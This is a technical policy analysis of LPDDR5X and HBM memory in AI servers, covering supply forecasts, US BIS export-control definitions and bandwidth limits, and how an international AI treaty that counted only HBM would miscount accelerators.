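TrendForce forecasts that AI servers could overtake smartphones as the largest LPDRAM market between 2028 and 2030. It expects demand from Nvidia's GPU racks and from racks of Vera CPUs, and says that companies developing their own AI chips are beginning to evaluate this memory. The near-term part of its analysis uses suppliers' 2027 allocation plans, but TrendForce does not explain how it extended the analysis to 2030. Its June 2026 announcement gives no volumes for servers or phones.

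*AI Servers Absorbing LPDRAM Capacity, Signaling Tight Supply as the New Norm* (TrendForce, 2026) compares how much LPDRAM phones and AI servers use, but the five-page report is available only to paying customers. Without its figures, outsiders can't tell how far apart the two markets are now or how fast AI servers' use would have to grow to catch up. Weak phone sales could also make that happen sooner. In the report's public summary, TrendForce expects high memory prices to reduce demand for consumer devices. It found that smartphone production had already fallen 1.7% in the first quarter of 2026, and it expected a sharper decline in the second.

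A more dramatic estimate comes from Citrini Research, an investment research firm. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA’s Rubin AI Platform Alone Will Devour More LPDDR Memory in 2027*, relays it from a social media account and does not describe the method. Citrini expects these amounts for 2027:

| Buyer | Estimated LPDDR demand in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, for the Rubin platform | over 6,000 million GB |
| Apple, for iPhones | 2,966 million GB |
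| Samsung | 2,724 million GB |

The figures for Apple and Samsung add up to 5,690 million GB, although Mujtaba gives the total as 5,720 million. Nvidia's estimated demand is at least 5% higher than either total. The Apple figure is plausible, since it would supply about 250 million iPhones with 12 GB each.

The 6,000 million GB that Citrini estimates for Nvidia would equip 3.9 million Vera CPUs at the announced 1,536 GB each. If all of these CPUs went into superchips, they would be paired with 7.8 million Rubin GPUs. Nvidia puts 40,000 of these GPUs in a 100-megawatt site, so the estimate would mean nearly 20 gigawatts of new data centers in a single year, a very large expansion. The number of GPUs would be lower if many of the CPUs went into racks without GPUs, and about twice as high if Nvidia used only the smaller modules.

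Citrini probably assumed the original memory configuration. A Chinese-language account of the same figures, 聯合新聞網's *LPDDR需求爆表！輝達Rubin平台明年所需將超過蘋果三星加總*, was online by May 18, 2026, more than three weeks before TrendForce reported the cut. The estimate isn't necessarily too high, because the cut reportedly left Nvidia's total demand unchanged.

Limited supply is a bigger problem for the estimate. If Citrini's 6,000 million GB is a fair measure of Nvidia's needs and suppliers meet only 60% of them, as TrendForce reported, Nvidia would receive about 3,600 million GB. That would be more than either Apple or Samsung is expected to need, but much less than their combined needs. The shortfall is only a rough estimate because Citrini and TrendForce may define demand differently.

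A week after TrendForce's announcement, Wang (2026) reported in *Nvidia Vera CPU strains LPDDR supply as AI servers tap phone memory* that unnamed sources in the electronics industry expect Nvidia to become the largest LPDDR buyer, ahead of Apple and Samsung's mobile division. This is more modest and easier to believe than Citrini's comparison, because Nvidia would only have to buy more than each company separately. Wang links the growth to AI PCs as well as servers, so some of the memory Nvidia buys may never enter a data center.

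These expectations are compatible with TrendForce's later date for the whole market. Many companies besides Apple and Samsung make phones, so Nvidia could buy more LPDDR than either of them, or even both combined, while phones as a group still used more than AI servers.

Neither TrendForce's announcement nor Mujtaba's article estimates how much LPDDR5X is already installed in AI servers. Calculating the total would require the number of systems in use and the memory configuration of each. Nvidia's product pages give maximum capacities, but not the number of systems sold in each configuration.

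## The US export rule on HBM, applied to LPDDR5X

The United States has controlled exports of HBM since December 2024, under a definition that LPDDR5X does not meet. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the control in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). In January 2026, BIS added a limit on the total memory bandwidth of AI chips for China, and LPDDR5X can count towards that limit.

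### How BIS defines HBM

BIS lists HBM under the code 3A090.c and defines it by a single measurement:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area of the package or stack in mm²

The rule controls memory with a bandwidth above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. If the stack is inside a package, the exporter must use the bandwidth and area of the whole package. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a February correction, clarifies that any DRAM above this threshold counts as HBM, whether or not it follows JEDEC's HBM standards. BIS stated in 2024 that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold.

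A limit on bandwidth alone would have been easy to avoid. If the limit were 1,000 GB/s per stack, a chip designer could replace one 1,200 GB/s stack with two half-size stacks of 600 GB/s each. Both would pass, and the chip's total memory bandwidth would be the same. But each smaller stack would have the same bandwidth density as the original, so the rule BIS chose still covers them.

Exporters need a license to send HBM to China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo, or to a recipient elsewhere that is headquartered in one of those places. BIS normally refuses, but it presumes approval for foreign companies that operate in China. The rule also covers HBM made abroad with American technology, software or tools, which can include HBM from the Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix.

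BIS gives two main reasons for singling out HBM. The first is that almost all advanced chips for AI data centers use it, and a fast processor cannot reach its full speed unless its memory keeps up. The second is that China's own AI chips depended on imported HBM, so cutting off the supply would slow their production. BIS describes the threshold as narrow, leaving out general consumer DRAM.

The control seems to have worked only partly. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* reports that Huawei and other Chinese companies stockpiled 7 million Samsung HBM chips in the month before the control took effect, and that Chinese buyers kept obtaining HBM through loopholes over the following year.

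### HBM already mounted beside a processor

The control covers HBM only as a separate component. Once a manufacturer has put it in the same package as a processor, and processing is the package's main function, 3A090.c no longer applies. The exporter then has to classify the finished chip by its arithmetic, using a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

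A data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is controlled whatever memory it uses. Intel's Crescent Island, which has only LPDDR5X, performs 1,300 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 10,400. BIS does not let exporters count the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros, but if Intel's figure included such a gain and the true TPP were half as high, the card would still be above the limit. The rule controls the accelerator, but a Chinese chip designer could buy the same LPDDR5X packages separately without a license under 3A090.c.

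BIS considers its controls on finished chips sufficient to cover the HBM inside them. This may leave a gap, because a chip with HBM but little processing power could fall below every TPP threshold, which would leave its HBM uncontrolled.

HBM also affects how BIS treats the processor. Under the February 2025 text, companies that manufacture or package advanced logic chips must presume that each one is a controlled data-center chip. One way to overcome the presumption is to show that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If the package contains no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. A designer who used LPDDR5X instead of HBM would qualify for the higher limits. These may no longer apply, since Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) reports that in November 2026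 BIS narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption.

### Exceptions and later changes

BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* allows companies to export some HBM to China without an individual license. The memory's bandwidth must be below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre. The exporter must be headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, sell directly to the designer of the finished chip, and ship directly to the site that will package it. The finished chips must normally stay below the performance thresholds for AI chips.

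If a company from the United States or an allied country runs the packaging site, it confirms in writing that it packaged the HBM and sent it to the right designer. Any other site has to return the finished chips to the exporter, which checks that they contain as many HBM units as it sent. If the counts differ by more than 1%, the exporter must stop further shipments until it explains the discrepancy. If it cannot, it has 60 days from finding the discrepancy to report it to BIS.

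The exception covers only slow HBM. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* noted in 2024 that the stack areas behind the limit of 3.3 GB/s per mm² were not known. As a rough calculation, a 100 mm² stack could have at most 330 GB/s, little more than a quarter of the bandwidth of an HBM3E stack.

A separate temporary license, valid until December 31, 2026, lets companies from outside the embargoed countries keep using Chinese factories to make products for other markets. Once HBM is inside a product that BIS does not treat as an AI item, that product can be used anywhere, including China. BIS added this provision because some consumer electronics might contain memory above the threshold.

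BIS changed its chip controls again in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. HBM kept its own category, 3A090.c. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a new control on data centers covers the chips listed under 3A090 except those in 3A090.c. Holland & Knight's overview, *Controls In The Cloud* (December 1, 2026), describes changes to licensing, chip factory rules and the treatment of data centers. The November rule also amends the part of the regulations that contains the HBM definition, so an exporter should check the February 2025 wording against the current text.

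The new data-center control sets a threshold for processing performance but not for memory. It applies to sites that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or another embargoed country. Reaching that total would take about 1,150 Crescent Island cards or at most 86 Rubin GPUs.

### How far LPDDR5X falls below the threshold

A 64-bit LPDDR5X package with a bandwidth of 76.8 GB/s would count as HBM only if it were smaller than 38.4 mm², or about 6 mm on each side. Package sizes vary, so the last column below assumes 12 by 14 mm for LPDDR5X and GDDR7, and 15 by 15 mm for HBM. The 15 mm comes from Wu and colleagues' estimate of how much of the processor's edge an HBM4 stack occupies. The HBM3E bandwidth is from Micron's *High-bandwidth memory*.

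| Memory | Bandwidth | Controlled if smaller than | Density at the assumed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPDDR5X, 64-bit package | 76.8 GB/s | 38.4 mm² | 0.46 GB/s per mm² |
| LPDDR5X, one package on a SOCAMM2 module | 38.4 GB/s | 19.2 mm² | 0.23 GB/s per mm² |
| GDDR7 chip | 128 GB/s | 64 mm² | 0.76 GB/s per mm² |
| HBM3E stack | 1,200 GB/s | 600 mm² | 5.3 GB/s per mm² |
| HBM4 stack | 2,048 GB/s | 1,024 mm² | 9.1 GB/s per mm² |

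On these assumptions, the LPDDR5X package is below the threshold by a factor of 4.4 and the SOCAMM2 package by a factor of almost 9. The HBM4 stack is above it by a factor of 4.6. Micron advertises an HBM4 product with more than 2.8 TB/s of bandwidth, which would exceed the threshold by a larger factor.

The result for SOCAMM2 does not depend on the assumed package size. A package cannot be smaller than the dies inside it, and Micron's largest module uses 32-gigabit dies. Fitting one of these dies into 19.2 mm² would require a density of 1.7 gigabits per square millimetre, almost six times the threshold BIS set in December 2024 for classifying DRAM as advanced.

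LPDDR6 is unlikely to reach the threshold either. A 12 by 14 mm package would need 336 GB/s. If it had four of LPDDR6's usual 24-bit connections, or 96 data wires, each wire would have to carry 28 gigabits per second, about three times the top speed of LPDDR5X. A phone memory with a much wider interface could still exceed the threshold, and BIS would then treat it as HBM.

### Definitions by stacking, capacity or name

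A rule on "stacked" DRAM would cover most LPDDR5X, including the memory in many phones. BIS uses a similar test to define advanced DRAM for a different purpose, restricting exports of equipment and other goods to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. Its earlier definition relied on the size of the circuit features, so a factory could increase density by stacking dies without coming under the control. In December 2024, BIS replaced that definition with one that covers DRAM with either a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre of package or stack.

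Micron's largest SOCAMM2 packages are far above the second limit. Each holds 64 GB, or 512 gigabits, and would need an area of nearly 1,800 mm² to stay below it. Micron's entire first SOCAMM module measured only 1,260 mm². A 16 GB phone package measuring 12 by 14 mm would have a density of 0.76 gigabits per square millimetre, also well above the limit. LPDDR5X therefore exceeds the limit on capacity per area, as HBM does, but not the limit on bandwidth per area.

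The December 2024 text is also inconsistent about units, because BIS sets the limit in gigabits but explains that density is measured in gigabytes, which are eight times larger. If the 64 GB package measured 12 by 14 mm, it would exceed the limit in either unit, but the phone package would exceed it only if the limit is in gigabits. BIS (2025) amended its chip controls again in January 2025, so these figures may be out of date.

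BIS's control on HBM applies whether or not the memory conforms to JEDEC's standards, so a manufacturer cannot avoid it by changing the interface slightly. A rule that named JEDEC's HBM standards would clearly exclude LPDDR5X, but manufacturers could avoid it that way, and the drafters would have to add each new standard to the list.

A definition that requires an interposer would miss SPHBM4, JEDEC's HBM variant for ordinary substrates. One that names only the HBM4 standard might also miss it, depending on whether the drafters treat SPHBM4 as a version of HBM4.

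The density test would probably cover SPHBM4. A stack measuring 15 by 15 mm would fall outside it only if its bandwidth were below 450 GB/s, less than a quarter of HBM4's. SPHBM4's different base die would not matter, because BIS includes HBM attached to a logic chip that serves as its control interface.

A manufacturer could instead try to lower the bandwidth density with a larger package, since the rule uses the package's area when there is one. At HBM4's bandwidth, the package would have to exceed 1,024 mm², or 32 mm on each side if it were square. That is larger than the biggest processor die that lithography can print, and placing several such packages close to a processor would be difficult. Slower memory would need a smaller package, because the required area shrinks with the bandwidth.

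| Definition | HBM4 | SPHBM4 | LPDDR5X |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 GB/s per mm² | included | probably included | excluded |
| Stacked DRAM | included | included | usually included |
| DRAM on an interposer | included | excluded on an ordinary substrate | excluded |
| JEDEC's HBM4 standard by name | included | depends on the drafting | excluded |

### The limit on total DRAM bandwidth

The January 2026 rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), concerns finished AI chips exported from the United States to China and Macau. BIS previously presumed denial for such exports. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. BIS names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of qualifying chips. It still presumes denial for any chip that reaches either limit.

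Total DRAM bandwidth is the combined bandwidth between a chip and all its DRAM, inside or outside its package. BIS mentions HBM and GDDR as examples, and the definition is broad enough to include LPDDR5X. Applied to chips described earlier, it gives these results:

| Chip | Memory | Total DRAM bandwidth | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Crescent Island | LPDDR5X | 1,536 GB/s | 24% |
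| GPU of the GH200, 144 GB version | HBM3e | 4,900 GB/s | 75% |
| Google Ironwood | HBM3E | 7,370 GB/s | 113% |
| GPU of the GB200 | HBM3E | 8,000 GB/s | 123% |
| Nvidia Rubin | HBM4 | 19,200 GB/s | 295% |

Crescent Island is well below both limits, but it doesn't qualify yet. The new BIS policy covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States in January 2026, and Intel was still sending out samples in October. Whether Qualcomm's AI200 is under the bandwidth limit may depend on whether the limit applies to the whole card or to each chip. The card has about 7,400 GB/s, which is over the limit, but it probably contains at least four processor dies. If each die is a separate chip with a quarter of the memory, each has about 1,850 GB/s, which is under the limit.

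The two rules target different ways of obtaining AI chips. The HBM control is meant to stop Chinese companies from building their own accelerators with imported memory, so it applies to a single stack before anyone knows which chip will use it. The January rule limits how capable an accelerator they can buy ready-made. A designer who replaced HBM with LPDDR5X would avoid the HBM control, but the January rule's bandwidth limit would still apply. Four HBM4 stacks at JEDEC's speed would exceed that limit of 6,500 GB/s, and so would 85 LPDDR5X packages.

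A limit per chip does not restrict the number of chips, so BIS also capped the combined TPP of a product's exports to China and Macau at half of what the supplier has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from every shipment, and the tests must cover memory bandwidth.

### Whether LPDDR5X attached to a CPU counts

On Nvidia's superchips, the GPU reaches LPDDR5X through the CPU, and the bandwidth of this connection does not appear to count towards the GPU's limit. BIS excludes DRAM that a chip reaches over an interconnect, provided the exporter reports the link as "interconnect bandwidth". Interconnect bandwidth covers all of a chip's inputs and outputs except connections to other chips in the same package. The Grace CPU and its GPU are in separate packages on a board, so the link between them, NVLink-C2C, is an interconnect.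 The exporter has to report the link's bandwidth, but the rule sets no limit on it.

If Nvidia put the CPU and GPU in one package, the link between them would no longer count as an interconnect. BIS requires exporters to include all DRAM bandwidth that the interconnect figure leaves out, so the LPDDR5X would count. This would change little for the GH200, because the link can deliver at most 450 GB/s from LPDDR5X, for a total of about 5,350 GB/s. But a GPU with 6,000 GB/s of HBM bandwidth and a 900 GB/s link to a Vera CPU's memory would exceed the limit only if the GPU and CPU shared a package.

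A designer could use this distinction to add memory without approaching the limit by placing LPDDR5X behind a separate controller chip. BIS reviews each license application individually, so it would see the faster interconnect and could refuse the license.

The rule is less strict about capacity. Exporters have to declare how much DRAM is in the chip's own package, but BIS does not limit that amount or ask how much memory is outside the package. The declared capacity would be 144 GB for a GH200 with 144 GB of HBM and 480 GB of LPDDR5X, and zero for a Crescent Island card with 480 GB on its circuit board.

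## What a treaty that counted only HBM would see and miss

US export rules control HBM as a component but restrict finished AI chips mainly based on their computing performance. International AI agreements drafted by researchers would similarly count AI chips, using HBM to recognize those chips or trace their production. None of the proposals below relies on HBM alone, so a treaty that counts only HBM is hypothetical. It is still worth testing because negotiators who want one simple thing to count could easily settle on HBM.

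### What published proposals say about memory

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, has published a full draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Each country would have to declare its larger clusters of AI chips and open them to inspection. The duty applies to any cluster that exceeds 16 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs in either arithmetic or "accelerator memory". The arithmetic limit is a TPP of 253,184, and the memory limit is

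16 × 80 GB = 1,280 GB

The memory limit is meant to stop developers from spreading a prohibited training run over many small clusters. Scher and colleagues otherwise consider HBM less important than operations per second.

Their definitions don't specify which memory belongs to an accelerator. The H100's 80 GB is all HBM, and the 1,280 GB figure leaves out the memory of the CPUs in the same servers, so Grace's LPDDR5X probably wouldn't count. On Intel's Crescent Island card, LPDDR5X is the accelerator's own main memory, so it probably would count. The table shows how many units exceed each limit, assuming the GH200's GPU has the same arithmetic throughput as an H100.

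| Hardware | Arithmetic limit | Memory limit, HBM only | Memory limit, HBM and LPDDR5X |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH200 with 96 GB of HBM and 480 GB of LPDDR5X | 17 | 14 | 3 |
| Vera Rubin superchip, full or halved LPDDR5X | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Crescent Island, 160 GB | 25 | never | 9 |
| Crescent Island, 480 GB | 25 | never | 3 |

An owner must declare hardware that exceeds either limit, so the limit reached first determines how much can go undeclared. The definition of memory matters a great deal for the GH200 but makes no difference for Vera Rubin, because the two GPUs in a single superchip already exceed the arithmetic limit. If the drafters replaced "accelerator memory" with "HBM", an owner could keep 24 Crescent Island cards without declaring them, instead of eight or two.

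Under the draft's production rules, inspectors would also monitor the factories that make HBM, along with those that make, test and package the processors. Scher and colleagues suggest HBM production as one place to start because two or three companies dominate it. They also expect inspectors to recognize current AI chips partly by their large HBM capacity, but note that chip designs will change.

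One definition in the draft may be broader than Scher and colleagues intended. It classes every integrated circuit made on a 28-nanometre process or better as an "advanced computer chip". Memory makers describe their current DRAM processes as 10-nanometre class, so the definition, read literally, includes the LPDDR5X in phones. A country in the coalition would then need permission to sell phone memory to a country outside it. Scher and colleagues expect their production controls to have little effect outside AI, so a final text would probably exempt such memory.

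Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also base their system on AI chips. They argue that verification intrudes least when it tracks something bulky that is used mainly for large-scale AI. On both criteria they prefer chips to data, algorithms, staff, electricity and water, but they do not assess memory separately. Inspectors would check the location and owner of randomly selected chips from manufacture to destruction. An earlier study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), describes an agreement under which states would report the location, technical specifications and unique identifier of each cutting-edge AI chip. Memory could be one of those specifications.

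*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) surveys eight proposals, including the two from Scher and Baker and their colleagues. Six would track chip production, and seven would keep a registry of chip locations. The survey has no category for counting memory, but production tracking is broad enough to include HBM monitoring.

### What an inspector would record

A treaty body could count HBM to estimate how many accelerators a country has, to estimate what they can train or serve, or to detect secretly produced accelerators. An HBM-only count of the same machine can work for one of these purposes and fail for another.

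| System | HBM recorded | Number of accelerators | What the system can train or serve | Undeclared production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 13.4 TB | correct (72) if the GPU model is known | omits 17 TB of LPDDR5X | missing HBM could reveal it |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, full LPDDR5X | 20.7 TB | correct (72) if the GPU model is known | omits 54 TB of LPDDR5X | missing HBM could reveal it |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, halved LPDDR5X | 20.7 TB | correct (72) if the GPU model is known | omits 27.6 TB of LPDDR5X | missing HBM could reveal it |
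| Vera CPU Rack | zero | correct (none) | omits 256 CPUs and 200 TB of LPDDR5X | no trace |
| Server with eight Crescent Island cards | zero | wrong (eight) | omits the whole server | no trace |

### Estimating the number of accelerators

An inspector can estimate the number of accelerators by dividing the HBM total by the amount in each GPU, but the result depends heavily on the model. A total of 20.7 TB could belong to 72 Rubin GPUs, about 111 GPUs of the GB200 type, 216 GH200s with 96 GB each, or 259 H100s. An inspector inside a data center can find out which model is installed, but can also count the GPUs directly, so the HBM figure serves only as a check. The conversion matters more at a memory factory, where the inspector may not know which GPU each stack will go into.

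Counting stacks instead of gigabytes gives a consistent measure for the current generations, since the GB200 and Vera Rubin racks both have 576 stacks, or eight per GPU. But Ma and Patterson list only four stacks per GPU for HBM2 and five for the next two generations, before the increase to eight for HBM3E and HBM4. The maximum number of DRAM dies in a stack also rose, from four in the first HBM to 16 in HBM4.

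The amount of HBM per GPU can also change within a generation. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* reported on August 4, 2026, that Nvidia was reconsidering the memory of Rubin Ultra, a planned successor to Rubin. From 2025 until mid-2026, Nvidia had planned to use stacks of 12 dies of HBM4e, a faster version of HBM4. It then began to evaluate eight-die HBM4e stacks and HBM4 stacks of 12 or eight dies, but had not made a final choice. TrendForce attributes this to an expected shortage of DRAM capacity in 2027 and uncertainty about when the 12-die HBM4e stack will pass its tests and reach volume production. Several cloud companies were also considering less HBM for their own AI chips.

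TrendForce describes a trade-off between the HBM in each GPU and the number of GPUs that Nvidia can ship. If the capacity of each die and the number of stacks per GPU stay the same, the DRAM for 100 GPUs with 12-die stacks could supply 150 GPUs with eight-die stacks. An inspector who counted gigabytes at the factory and assumed 12-die stacks when the GPUs had eight-die stacks would miss a third of the GPUs.

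The error could be large in 2027, when TrendForce expects HBM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by 50 to 60%. If Nvidia's supply grew at that rate and all of it went into GPUs with a third less HBM, the number of GPUs could reach 2.25 to 2.4 times its earlier level, while the inspector's estimate would reach only 1.5 to 1.6 times. This is a high-end estimate, since TrendForce says Nvidia's main aim for Rubin Ultra is faster memory, with shipping more GPUs second. A treaty body could avoid the error by requiring Nvidia to report every memory configuration, but it would then depend on information about GPUs as well as HBM.

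### Estimating what the accelerators can train or serve

Two racks with the same HBM capacity can differ greatly in memory bandwidth. The GB300 and Vera Rubin racks both have 20.7 TB of HBM, but Vera Rubin's is about 2.4 times as fast. Rubin Ultra's bandwidth could also vary, depending on whether it uses HBM4e or HBM4. TrendForce expects 14 to 16 gigabits per second per pin with HBM4e and 11 to 12 with HBM4, so two versions with the same capacity could differ in bandwidth by up to 45%.

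Measuring HBM bandwidth instead of capacity would help, but bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), peak arithmetic in the 16-bit BF16 format rose about sevenfold from Nvidia's A100 to its B200, while HBM bandwidth rose about fourfold. A treaty that capped total HBM bandwidth would therefore have allowed almost twice as much arithmetic with B200s as with A100s.

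The full and halved Vera Rubin racks differ only in LPDDR5X, which affects the largest model that fits during training. At 16 bytes per weight, before activations, the limits are:

| Rack | HBM only | HBM and LPDDR5X |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 0.8 trillion weights | 1.9 trillion |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, halved LPDDR5X | 1.3 trillion | 3.0 trillion |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, full LPDDR5X | 1.3 trillion | 4.7 trillion |

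Counting only HBM would understate the size of the largest trainable model by a factor of 2.3 for the GB200 and the halved Vera Rubin rack, and by 3.6 for the full Vera Rubin rack. These figures assume that offloading the optimizer state works as well on a whole rack as it did in tests on up to 16 GH200s.

The extra capacity is useful mainly for fine-tuning. At 40% of peak speed, one Vera Rubin rack would need about 17 years to train a model with three trillion weights on 15 trillion tokens, but it could fine-tune the same model on a billion tokens in about ten hours. Without LPDDR5X, the developer would need three racks to hold the training data. Counting LPDDR5X would therefore make sense in a treaty meant to limit who can adapt very large existing models.

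LPDDR5X matters much less for a treaty that limits total operations. At the same 40% utilization, either Vera Rubin rack would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 23 days. Better use of memory can make a run more efficient, but it does not raise the GPUs' peak speed. An inspector enforcing this limit who recorded the same figure for both racks would be nearly right.

Serving models is an intermediate case, because more LPDDR5X provides room to store paused conversations and rarely used models but adds little speed. An inspector who looked only at HBM could therefore estimate the rack's output more accurately than the number of users or models it can support.

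An HBM-only count would record zero for the Vera CPU Rack, which is close to correct as a measure of the rack's ability to train a large model by itself. The zero is misleading for a site where a shortage of CPUs would leave GPUs waiting during reinforcement learning, because adding CPU racks there would speed up training without changing the recorded HBM.

An HBM-only treaty would wrongly count accelerators without HBM as zero. A thousand Crescent Island cards have slightly more peak arithmetic throughput than a Vera Rubin rack. If they sustained 40% of that peak, they would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 22 days. No one appears to have demonstrated such a run, but the treaty would not require the owner to declare the cards.

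### Detecting undeclared production

A treaty body could look for secret accelerators by comparing the HBM that factories ship with the HBM in declared accelerators, spare parts and scrap. A shortfall would mean some HBM had gone elsewhere. US export rules already require a similar comparison at some packaging sites, with a tolerance of 1%.

A 1% margin is large when applied to a whole industry. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. A 1% error could hide the HBM for 15,000 to 20,000 of these GPUs, enough for about a thousand clusters at the draft's limit of 16. A country could instead use them to build a sizable data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Checking serial numbers on individual stacks would be much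 more precise than checking totals.

A production count also misses HBM that companies already hold when the treaty begins. Chinese companies reportedly stockpiled 7 million HBM chips before the US control. If each chip was a complete stack, that would be enough for 875,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. The treaty body would have to find such stocks by other means.

Within these limits, counting HBM could reveal an undeclared GB200 or Vera Rubin rack, because building one requires diverting 576 stacks. It would not reveal an undeclared CPU rack or a factory making Crescent Island cards. The amount of LPDDR5X in a Vera Rubin rack does not affect this comparison.

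### The case for counting only HBM

HBM is hard to make, and only three companies make it, so monitoring them is realistic. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of security features for AI hardware, describes HBM as an important part of all leading accelerators. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, puts the largest maker's market share at about 57%. It also gives the HBM market a score of 4,174 on a common index of concentration, on which a monopoly scores 10,000.

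Leading training systems also still depend on HBM. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* compares accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon Web Services, all of which use it, and Meta switched to it when it wanted a chip for training. A developer who used LPDDR5X accelerators to avoid the count would need many more processors for the same arithmetic, and a network to connect them. One Vera Rubin rack provides about as much arithmetic as a thousand Crescent Island cards, which fill 125 servers.

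LPDDR5X fails Baker and colleagues' test of specialization because phones and laptops use it too. A treaty body that tracked every package would have to follow hundreds of millions of consumer devices a year to find the memory in a much smaller number of servers. Few governments would accept that intrusion, and most of the records would have nothing to do with AI.

The treaty body can also estimate the maximum amount of LPDDR5X in Nvidia's GPU racks without counting it. Nvidia states that a Vera CPU holds at most 1.5 TB, so an inspector who knows that a site has 100 Vera Rubin NVL72 racks can assume 5.4 PB. This will not be an underestimate as long as Nvidia's figure is correct. It would be twice the true amount if the racks had half the maximum memory, but an overestimate may be acceptable in a treaty that aims to limit risk. The method fails for CPU racks because their number can't be inferred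 from the number of GPUs.

Other steps in production are even more concentrated than HBM manufacturing, which weakens the argument from concentration. In the same study of chokepoints, TSMC, a Taiwanese chip manufacturer, has about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins processors and memory, for a concentration index of 8,100. A single company supplies 86% of AI accelerators. A treaty body at the packaging plants would have fewer companies to monitor than at the HBM factories, and it would see finished accelerators and how much HBM each contains. HBM is therefore a good second place to check, but production data alone give little reason to check only HBM.

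### The case against

Under an HBM-only count, an owner of Nvidia racks would declare almost everything that matters for a limit on operations, while an owner of HBM-free accelerators would declare nothing. Countries and companies that wanted to avoid inspection would therefore have a strong reason to choose HBM-free accelerators, and chip designers would have a reason to offer them.

Some designers already avoid HBM for commercial reasons. Intel and Qualcomm use LPDDR5X, while Groq and Cerebras use SRAM. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* describes Groq's processor as having hundreds of megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of about 80 TB/s, and Cerebras's wafer-sized processor as having tens of gigabytes with a bandwidth measured in petabytes per second. Both SRAM designs give up capacity for speed, so a large model needs many chips. Chips without HBM now compete with HBM-based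 ones on cost and performance. A treaty that counted only HBM would also free them from inspection, which could justify using slower or less efficient machines.

A secret site with such hardware could also be too small for satellites to detect reliably, and HBM records would not point to it. A thousand Crescent Island cards draw 350 kilowatts. Even if the rest of the site tripled that, the total would be about a tenth of the power needed for reliable detection.

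A treaty that counted only HBM would miss the LPDDR5X in Nvidia racks. That memory matters for fine-tuning and for the number of users a site can serve, but an inspector can estimate the maximum amount from the number of superchips. The treaty would also record zero for accelerators that have no HBM, which is a more serious problem because no amount of information about HBM can correct it. Adding another count could reduce both problems.

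### Declaring all the memory in each server

The simplest addition is to require the owner of each AI server to declare all of its memory. This would add little work at a declared site, because servers already identify their memory at startup and Scher and colleagues already propose that countries update their register of clusters at least every 90 days. That register covers the location, type, number and connections of the AI chips. The owner could add the type and capacity of the memory and the rate at which an accelerator can read it. Without that rate, the register would not distinguish DDR5 behind PCIe from LPDDR5X behind NVLink-C2C.

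Baker and colleagues consider information about who owns AI hardware less sensitive than information about how the owners use it, so companies might accept this declaration more readily than monitoring of their workloads. Checking the declaration would take more work, because an inspector would have to examine at least a sample of the 288 modules in each Vera Rubin rack.

The main gap is that the owner could install larger modules after the inspection. Even if the owner reported the change honestly, the register could be wrong for up to 90 days. Seals on the servers could reveal a module swap but would slow ordinary repairs. The declaration would also do little to detect secret production, since an owner who hides a server will not declare its memory.

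The treaty would also have to define an AI server by something other than memory. If it counted any machine with more than 1,280 GB of DRAM, a single Vera CPU with 1.5 TB would qualify, as would a database server with 2 TB of DDR5. If it covered only servers with accelerators, it would exclude the Vera CPU Rack. Declaring DRAM would also reveal little about Groq's and Cerebras's machines, which keep their data in SRAM.

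### Counting SOCAMM2 modules

A treaty body could track only SOCAMM2 modules rather than all LPDDR5X. Phones do not use these modules, so the body would not have to track consumer devices. The companies that have announced modules are the three HBM makers, so inspectors could count modules during the visits they would already make to count HBM. If the treaty required a unique number in each module's identification chip, inspectors could match the modules in a server with the makers' sales records.

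The count would have to include capacity, because the full and halved Vera Rubin racks have the same number of modules. A Vera CPU Rack has no HBM, but its 2,048 modules would make it stand out in the records.

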